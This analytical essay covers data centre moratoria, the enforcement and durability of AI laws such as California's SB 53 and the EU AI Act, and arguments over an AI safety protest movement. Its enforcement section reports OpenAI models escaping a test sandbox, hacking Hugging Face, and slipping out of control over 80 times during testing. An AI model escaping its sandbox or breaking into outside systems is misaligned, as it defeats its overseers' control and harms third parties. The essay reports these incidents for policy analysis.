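Candidates are well placed to make that connection, and several who called for data centre moratoria won in November 2026. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who focused on an immediate moratorium, unseated Governor Greg Abbott of Texas. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, came to back a moratorium during the campaign and won re-election. Krueger sees these races as part of a wider revolt and argues that voters want a pause on AI development itself.

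The races don't show that, because both candidates promised to restrict data centres. A voter who wanted cheaper electricity and had no opinion about AI models could have supported either. Abbott had already paused grid connections for data centres, so Texans weren't choosing whether to restrict them. Krueger's better evidence comes from polls in which most Americans said American AI companies should pause until Congress acts, even though Chinese companies might continue.

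Politicians who win on data centres may still be more willing to regulate AI models. They have seen that opposing the industry can be popular, and they may owe its donors nothing. Some already link the two issues, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who wants her party to make a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence its top priorities.

Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, two newly elected Democrats who joined the November call for a national moratorium, will take their seats in January 2027. If members like them also push for safety tests and penalties for AI developers, anger at data centres will have helped to elect supporters of AI rules. But they could keep their promises to voters by dealing only with electricity bills and building permits.

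## Do AI rules need public support to be enforced and to last?

Public support can help an AI law survive attempts to repeal or override it, but it has so far done little to get the new AI laws enforced. When states have sued AI companies, they have mostly relied on general consumer protection laws.

### How a law can fail after it passes

A law can fail without being repealed. Legislators can postpone it or underfund the agency that enforces it. Officials can interpret its requirements so narrowly that they apply to few cases. Companies can ask a court to strike it down, and Congress can override a state law with a federal one.

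| What goes wrong | Who decides | What public attention can do |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Legislators | Some good, if people notice in time |
| Thin budget | Legislators and executives, usually every year | Little, because the sums are a tiny part of a large budget |
| Narrow wording or guidance | Drafters, then agency officials | Little, because few voters read it |
| Lawsuit | Judges | Almost nothing directly |
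| Preemption | Congress | A lot, if members have to vote on it openly |
| Repeal | Legislators | A lot, for the law or against it |

The obstacles that stop most federal bills also protect existing laws, because a repeal has to pass the same stages. They don't protect budgets, though, so an office can get weaker without anyone voting against it if its funding stays flat while its work doubles.

### Why some reforms last

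In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed. Most benefited the general public at the expense of organised groups, as strong AI rules would. The public usually loses interest once such a law passes, while the groups keep lobbying. He found that reforms lasted when they changed what those groups wanted or were able to do.

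Airline deregulation is one of his successes. Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency responsible. New airlines entered the market and old ones reorganised around hub airports, so a return to the old system would have disrupted companies that had once benefited from it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, was less durable. Nothing stopped the same groups from asking for new breaks, and Congress granted many of them.

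Airline deregulation counts against the claim that a policy lasts only if the public actively defends it, since travellers never had to campaign to keep it. But deregulation removed rules, while a law that adds rules needs someone to enforce it for as long as it lasts.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act shows that a mobilised public can also get a law repealed. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. In 1988 Congress voted by large majorities to limit what enrollees paid for long hospital stays and other care, and to cover more prescription drugs. The law made enrollees pay for all of this themselves, through a small extra monthly premium and, for the better-off, a surcharge equal to 15% of their income tax bill, up to $800 a person in 1989.

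The surcharge began before most of the drug benefit did, and many of those who would pay the most already had private insurance for the same costs. Others wrongly believed that everyone would owe $800. In August 1989 angry pensioners in Chicago surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, who chaired the House tax committee. Congress repealed most of the act that November, 17 months after passing it.

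The cost of strong AI rules would fall on companies rather than pensioners, so a revolt like this is less likely. But the rules' main benefit would be a disaster that doesn't happen, which gives voters little to defend. If Patashnik is right, an AI law might be defended most reliably by groups with a stake in it, such as the auditors that Illinois now requires or developers that have already paid to comply.

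### Do companies obey laws they consider legitimate?

Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler supports Krueger's worry about speed limits, that people ignore rules they don't regard as legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler asked 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later, how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought the police and courts were legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and views of legitimacy predicted people's behaviour better than how likely they thought they were to be caught. Interviewees judged legitimacy largely by whether the authorities treated people fairly.

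Tyler studied individuals' self-reported behaviour. A large AI developer has lawyers to estimate the cost of a violation and investors who may want it to take the risk. Its managers may respect the law but could come under pressure from a competitor that doesn't.

The public may also influence companies more directly. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton compared 14 pulp mills in four countries. They found that regulation had forced all of them to cut pollution, and that pressure from neighbours and environmental groups helped explain why some went further than the law required. This kind of pressure may work less well on AI companies, because people who live near a pulp mill can smell it, but outsiders can't tell whether an AI company has skipped a safety test unless someone inside reports it.

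SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protection now covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not qualify. The change attracted far less attention than the signing of the law.

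### Europe postponed part of its AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

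Businesses had lobbied hard for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Technology trade associations also wanted one, and the Trump administration was attacking European digital rules in general. The companies had a reasonable argument, because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. The European Commission proposed the delay that November.

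In the same month, 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to drop its wider plans to loosen digital rules, which also affected data protection. They described the plans as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history, but the delay still went ahead.

Opponents of the delay could find only indirect support in polls. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84% of Europeans agreed that AI in the workplace needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The survey had no question about giving companies 16 more months to prepare, and few people could have had a firm opinion on that. Patashnik's research suggests another reason the deadline was easy to move. Without finished standards, many companies had probably not spent much on compliance, so few had any investment to protect.

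The same amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). Grok, xAI's chatbot, had drawn widespread outrage in January 2026 because people were using it to undress women and children in photographs.

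The contrast suggests that rules against visible harms do better than technical duties, but the rules also differ in how they affect businesses. A ban on nudification costs most businesses nothing, while the high-risk duties would affect employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe. The delay also left the duties for general-purpose models in force, even though few voters know about those either.

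### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In December 2025, after Congress had twice declined to block state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order against them. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law.

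The Justice Department has supported xAI in at least two lawsuits against states. In April 2026 it joined the company's case against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. In August it filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Neither case concerns a frontier safety law, but the Minnesota case shows that a law against a visible harm can still face a serious legal challenge.

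(The department created a different task force in November 2026 to coordinate its own cases against AI misuse, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

Colorado's law never took effect. Legislators passed it in 2024, in 2025 postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. The federal lawsuit may have hastened the repeal, but companies had been lobbying for changes since 2024, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal in July that still singled out the repealed law.

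Companies can also sue without federal help. In December 2025, xAI challenged a California law that makes developers describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The American Bazaar reports that the judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That should encourage supporters of SB 53, which also depends on forcing companies to publish information. But in 2025 another federal court struck down much of California's election deepfake law because it conflicted with federal law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

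Public opposition helped defeat preemption in the Senate, but it has much less influence over a lawsuit. Voters can still punish a governor or attorney general who gives up defending a law, but only if they know the law exists.

### Popular data centre pauses can lose in court

Developers have also sued towns and counties over data centre moratoria. Their claims include officials exceeding their authority and violations of due process and equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. In Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*, developers across the country say local governments wrote the moratoria to stop particular projects.

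The results so far are mixed. Akers's *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge largely dismissed the developer DC BLOX's challenge to Nashville's data center moratorium. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that DC BLOX had been inconsistent about what kind of property right it was claiming, and that the judge left it free to try again.

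Other local governments have lost in court. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a one-year pause after a developer had spent $11 million planning a 750-megawatt project, and a state judge exempted the developer, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Imperial County, California, lost because an emergency moratorium requires evidence of a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and the court found too little evidence of one, according to Dodd (2026), *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*.

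A pause on data centres can fail before it reaches a judge. The board of Logan County, Illinois, approved a 12-month moratorium in May 2026, but the county's state's attorney declared it invalid. Officials could then consider a $5 billion data centre as early as August, according to *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026).

These decisions depended on timing, evidence and legal authority, not on how many residents opposed data centres. A county that wants its pause to last may therefore gain more from hiring a good lawyer than from bringing additional opponents to the hearing.

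### What states and the EU have enforced so far

California does not seem to have fined anyone under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its safety plan. Failing to follow a published plan would violate SB 53, but OpenAI denied breaking its plan, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

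A harder test came that July, when OpenAI's models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off their usual safety filters to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI didn't have to report this to the state. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Reports under the law aren't public, so outsiders can't easily check whether companies are filing them.

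Scott Wiener told KQED after the attack that he still thought the law was strong. By September he was arguing that Governor Newsom should have accepted the original bill, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That bill might have covered the attack because it required reports when a model acted on its own in ways that clearly raised the risk of critical harm.

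The attack drew enough attention for officials to use other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

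California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the state can treat a violation of another law as unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and, without proper oversight, tested models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

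This is some evidence that AI rules need public support to be enforced, since a widely reported incident led to an investigation and then a lawsuit within four months. It also suggests that enforcement can depend as much on old, broad laws as on new AI rules. But the court has not decided anything yet, and Bonta might have sued over an attack this serious even if few people had heard of it.

On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups can't enforce SB 53 themselves, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties.

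The other frontier laws have been tested even less. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. It doesn't seem to have fined any yet, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission took two years to investigate the social network X and fine it €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

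### Whether regulators need staff more than public support

Another view is that enforcement mainly depends on technical staff, access to models and secure funding. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check those disclosures. The report argues that for this to work, California needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents.

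California's case against OpenAI suggests that public support can't replace access to a company's records. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's claim that its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Public anger may have encouraged Bonta to demand the records, but it couldn't give his investigators the information in them. Bank examiners, by contrast, can inspect a bank's books before anything goes wrong.

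Regulators also have to compete with AI companies for staff. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that in late 2025 Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and some "investigative technologists". One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's emergency services office, but another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

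Public anger can also push regulators towards cases that make headlines. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and ChatGPT is the AI product most of them know. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in what the Florida Attorney General's Office called the first such lawsuit by a state. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI on a single day for marketing its products as safe, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. These may be good cases, since the alleged harms to children are serious, but they would not reveal whether a less famous developer was skipping its safety tests.

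Pursuing the most visible company could also discourage others from disclosing incidents. When KQED reported on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping from a test. If companies can be sued over what they disclose but face no penalty for staying silent, they have a reason to say nothing. Regulators with regular access to every large developer would depend less on what companies chose to reveal.

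A regulator's staff and its access to companies depend on laws and budgets that legislators have to approve. Public pressure may help to secure them, but it would be more useful if it didn't have to be repeated every year. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's new AI office, gets most of its money by charging the banks and insurers it supervises. If legislators passed a similar charge on AI developers while voters were paying attention, it could keep the office running after voters lost interest.

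## Should AI safety advocates try to build a popular movement?

AI safety advocates have good reason to help organise people who already want AI regulated, but it is much less clear that they could build a mass movement and keep it focused on catastrophic risk. Their own protests are small, and the larger groups that have begun to join them mostly care about other issues.

### The case for a movement

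Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that AI safety groups can't overcome AI companies' greater money and influence with a persuasive argument, so they need allies with power of their own. He expects those allies to protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, not extinction. McCoy blames all these problems on a small set of investors and executives who answer to nobody. He would put people whom AI has already harmed at the centre of the campaign because he thinks they will fight hardest.

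John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but also wants to recruit people through other concerns about AI, which he calls "side roads". He gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman would recruit the whole family. He thinks the hard part is persuading people that they can make a difference, not persuading them that superintelligence is bad.

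Celia Ford, who interviewed both men for Transformer, argues that keeping quiet has drawbacks too. The AI safety community mostly worked out of public view, which left the public debate to lobbyists, populist politicians and a few radicalised individuals. Many insiders fear that everyday concerns would push extinction off the agenda. Ford replies that it is barely on the agenda now, since every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll ranked it last among their worries about AI.

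Other supporters of a movement point to the veto of SB 1047 in California. Companies fought the bill even though these supporters considered it moderate, so the supporters doubt that experts can persuade the industry to accept any worthwhile rule. They want a movement that makes much stricter measures, including a pause, politically possible. The weaker law that followed a year later gives this argument some support, but the veto shows only that expert persuasion failed once, not that a movement would have succeeded.

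*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that public anger is coming whether or not AI safety advocates want it, and calls on established reformers and grassroots activists to work together for this reason. If the essay is right, a popular movement will form anyway, and advocates can only decide whether to take part.

### How many people have turned up

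Protests against advanced AI have grown quickly in London but not in San Francisco. The table gives the turnout at six of them.

| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI UK's first, London | 2 |
| March 2026 (Saturday) | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 17 September 2026 (Thursday) | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 (Tuesday) | National walkout, San Francisco site | About two dozen |
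| 21 November 2026 (Saturday) | PauseAI UK, London | Hundreds, or about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 (Saturday) | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

The September figure comes from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), and the October figure from KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), which reports that activists also rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. Both protests were on working days, which probably reduced attendance. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts attendance at the November march at about 1,000, while Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds.

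Far more people will sign up for a campaign than march for it. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI UK's campaign within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. If 20,000 people signed up and 1,000 marched two months later, about one in twenty turned out.

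The planned march on Washington shows how far organisers still are from building a popular movement. The campaign behind the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because it thinks a small march can send the wrong message. In May 2026 its page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target. The number may have risen a lot since September's warnings.

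Part of the problem may be who the early supporters are. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". By contrast, opponents of data centres had more than 800 local groups by mid-2026.

### Would a movement's demands go out of date?

Leicht's case against a movement, first published in September 2025, rests on predictions. Leicht expects that useful AI policies will keep changing and that nobody will be able to see whether they work, so the movement will drift towards other causes. Leicht also expects that its organisers will make real public support look manufactured, and that its worst moments will discredit the experts.

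People join a movement for a specific demand and can feel betrayed if that demand later changes. Leicht points out that a campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would make no sense today. He says the same of legal thresholds of about 10²⁵ training operations, but that example is less convincing because the EU still uses this threshold to decide which models face its heaviest duties.

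Leicht also cites Brexit. The campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different reasons for leaving, but the UK Independence Party did poorly after the campaign won. Yet the party's former leader, Nigel Farage, later led Reform UK to about 14% of the vote in the 2024 general election, mainly on immigration. A populist movement can therefore change its demands, but one that calls for a pause in AI development seems less likely to switch to demanding that auditors be accredited.

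Some campaigners have found a demand that doesn't depend on technical details, so better models won't make it obsolete. Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major lab to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. The novelist Robin Sloan joined its July march because of that demand, and would have stayed away from a march against AI in general (Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). But the demand is for a promise from executives rather than legislation, and somebody would still have to define "credibly".

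Progress on AI safety is hard to see because no statistic tracks the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could follow the number of deaths. Leicht warns that some apparent victories in AI might make things worse. If rules discourage companies from releasing powerful models, they may keep using them internally, where outsiders can't monitor them.

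The campaign against nuclear weapons had a similar problem, since nobody could measure the chance of a nuclear war. It still drew about a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. That campaign could count warheads and treaties, and AI campaigners could count laws passed, models audited or escapes from testing. The number of known escapes would rise, though, if companies reported them more honestly.

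### Would other causes take over?

Leicht expects anti-corporate feeling, environmental worries and fears about jobs to bring in most of a movement's members, and then to set its direction. In the 2026 ChinaTalk interview *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he explains why even people who all demand a pause could want different things. Someone who fears losing their job wants companies to stop putting AI agents into workplaces, but may not mind if the labs keep building better models for internal use. Someone who fears extinction would find that outcome especially alarming.

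The national walkout of 20 October is an early test. Irreplaceable, the group that organised it, launched in August 2026, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labour unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations. Two of them, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, campaign mainly about advanced AI, while most of the others are progressive groups such as the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United. One sign in San Francisco read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

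However, extinction was still part of the walkout's message. Its page quotes someone who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and its demand to freeze AI development is close to what many AI safety campaigners want. The groups may not have had to choose between their causes yet.

The concern about capture looks stronger in Britain. Pull The Plug's call for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes mixed feelings about an earlier march by Pull The Plug and PauseAI, because its writer feared that superintelligence would kill everyone but otherwise liked AI and considered the worry about water use "dumb". A movement that needs both this writer and people who protest AI's water use will have trouble agreeing on a message.

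Accounts differ on who attends the American protests. A speaker at the protest described in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* thought most of the protesters expected AI to go rogue and kill everyone. Trazzi, who organises Stop the AI Race, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half of participants come from the AI safety community and half from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thinks a protest like this has to work that way.

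In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht uses Senator Bernie Sanders as his example of what such alliances produce. He argues that AI safety advocates gave Sanders a new reason for an old fight with corporations and got an ineffective data centre moratorium bill in return. But Sanders followed it in September with a bill to ban superintelligence, so in this case the ally moved towards the AI safety community's main concern, though neither bill is likely to pass soon.

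### Would organised support look fake?

Astroturfing is organised or paid advocacy made to look like spontaneous public feeling. Leicht thinks legislators treat a protest or a wave of calls mainly as a sign of how the wider public feels. If they learn that AI safety donors paid for the organising, they may ignore the protest or calls, and then ignore people who would have called anyway.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that her district is seriously worried about AI. Without organisers, 500 calls would arrive in 60% of worried districts and 10% of others. If she gets 500 calls, the chance that her district is worried rises to 86%. But if organisers can produce 500 calls in 80% of worried districts and 50% of others, the same calls raise the chance to only 62%, so they are still evidence of worry, but much weaker evidence.

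Whether a movement is grassroots matters less when legislators have other evidence of what voters want. Polls already show that most voters want AI rules, so calls and protests mainly show which voters care enough to act. A group that can get people to call can perhaps also get them to vote, regardless of who funds it. Calls organised as part of an experiment influenced Michigan legislators on an anti-bullying bill. Nancy Pelosi dismissed the Tea Party as astroturf in 2009, and national groups did help to run it, but its rallies still changed votes in Congress.

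Opponents also make the accusation when there is no mass movement. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for people's negative feelings about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the small protests of September 2026, the conservative site Legal Insurrection published *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026). Avoiding protests would not have protected AI safety groups from Sacks. But the accusation is easier to believe because much of the field's money comes from a few rich donors, so groups that depend on them should probably say so openly.

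### Do radicals help or harm moderates?

Leicht's last objection is that people will judge all AI safety work by the movement's worst behaviour. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical group affects support for a moderate one in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. People supported the moderate group more when they also read about a radical one. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical aims did not. The moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison.

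A study of real protests found something similar. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's main ring road in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, though other news could explain part of that change. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, also cites Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads. The public disliked it, but the lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping moderate groups win policy changes.

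These results don't mean that violence helps a cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in the 1968 presidential election, while nonviolent civil rights protests had helped the Democrats. Experiments that measure how people feel about a moderate group can also miss damage to the whole cause.

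Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but doubts that the public will see them that way in AI safety, where the same people and donors are involved with both. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired Sherman as director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the labs and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

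The inside game carries the same risk, though. Leicht notes that AI safety's reputation suffered badly after the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor later convicted of fraud.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a document listing names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to the man, for shooting at Altman's house.

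PauseAI, which already barred its members from any illegal activity, condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Both PauseAI and a more confrontational group, Stop AI, had issued similar statements in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made.

The dispute over data centres has also turned violent. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis legislator, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Kantrowitz (2026), in *The AI Data Center Backlash is Now Impossible to Ignore*, counted twelve bullet holes, close to where Gibson's eight-year-old son had been playing the day before.

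Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the Molotov attack. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might think violence is justified. But OpenAI's leaders have a strong interest in making their critics look dangerous, and a warning can still be true even if one listener responds to it with a crime.

Ford argues that organising restrains violence by giving angry people something useful to do. Decades of warnings about climate change have not led to the attacks on oil executives that Lehane's theory might predict. Many social media users with no apparent link to AI safety also cheered the attack on Altman, which suggests that the anger doesn't depend on any campaign group. *AI populism's warning shots*, an essay written the same week, treats such attacks as the extreme end of a wider refusal to accept AI, but acknowledges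 that the attackers' motives were unknown.

Research on earlier movements partly supports both sides. *Unwanted Children* (1986), Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow's study of protest in Italy between 1966 and 1973, found that the most serious violence grew as mass protest declined and small groups competed for the remaining activists. That supports Ford's view that a large, open movement can keep people away from violence, but it also suggests that a movement that grows quickly and then collapses could be dangerous. The man arrested in April had been in contact with a group that forbids violence, but that evidently didn't stop whoever threw the bottle from trying to burn down a house.

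### Can a movement stay out of party politics?

Ordinary Republicans and Democrats worry about AI at similar rates. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. But more Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That gap probably reflects who was president as much as attitudes toward AI.

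Data centres divide the parties more, especially in Congress. Most of the elected politicians who want to halt construction nationally are Democrats. Janssen's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (2026) takes the two men's shared hostility to AI as a sign that the backlash crosses party lines, but Bannon holds no office.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that his group must keep its cause from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. The list of partners for the October walkout suggests that this will be difficult, since hardly any of them appeal to conservatives. A reader of Transformer objected that a purely left-wing movement won't move a right-wing administration. Even in the new Congress, a bill will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto it.

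AI could become polarised even without a popular movement. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht predicts that politicians will attach AI to the issues they already campaign on, so that Sanders talks about corporations and Senator Josh Hawley about big tech. If so, a movement that recruited conservatives from the start might slow polarisation, while one that grew mainly by adding progressive groups would probably speed it up.

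### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would replace a broad movement with separate groups, each representing particular people on an issue they care about. His model is Encode, which began as a youth organisation and has worked on laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could represent artists on copyright or workers on automation. They would be harder for other causes to capture, and an embarrassing mistake by one would do less damage to the rest.

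The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws offers some evidence that groups can help AI safety advocates without sharing their concern about extinction. Child-safety groups and Tennessee's musicians both helped defeat the ban. But groups with a single concern can also settle for a concession on it. If the failed compromise between Senators Blackburn and Cruz had fully exempted child-safety laws, child-safety groups would have had less reason to defend other state AI laws.

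Such groups are not guaranteed to win on frontier AI either. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A narrow group that takes money from AI safety donors can also be accused of astroturfing, perhaps more easily if it says little about the donors' main concern.

### Is public attention what is missing?

Supporters of a movement think legislators already have workable proposals but lack a reason to defy the industry. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) argued in September that neither party was willing to use voters' widespread mistrust of AI labs. According to an article on Encode's website, Brad Carson of Public First said he would welcome another fight like the Bores race, despite the expensive defeat, because it had raised AI safety "as a salient issue". Adam Kovacevich, who leads a tech industry group, called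 this spin.

Leicht thinks public attention is more useful for blocking laws than for writing good ones. Once an issue becomes prominent, its fate depends on the economy and the national mood, and the details of policy suffer. He would therefore avoid publicizing frontier safety and let experts, officials and companies negotiate. He told ChinaTalk that worried officials may be enough, and that fear of AI-assisted hacking had already got the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, involved. But the federal reviews of new models that followed are only voluntary.

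In the same interview, he also doubted that AI safety would become a major political issue, because he could see few warning signs that would frighten people without being catastrophes themselves. The rush to join PauseAI UK a few weeks later is evidence against this, as is an exit poll in which 56% of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people named issues such as the cost of living. The poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about dangerous models.

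AI safety groups have more money relative to their opponents than McCoy's argument implies. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that in the 2026 elections, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million and those that wanted lighter ones spent $27.9 million. This supports Leicht's claim that the dispute isn't one of poor charities against a rich industry. However, most of Public First's known money came from Anthropic, and a movement that depends on one AI company to outspend the others may find it hard to campaign for rules that company opposes.

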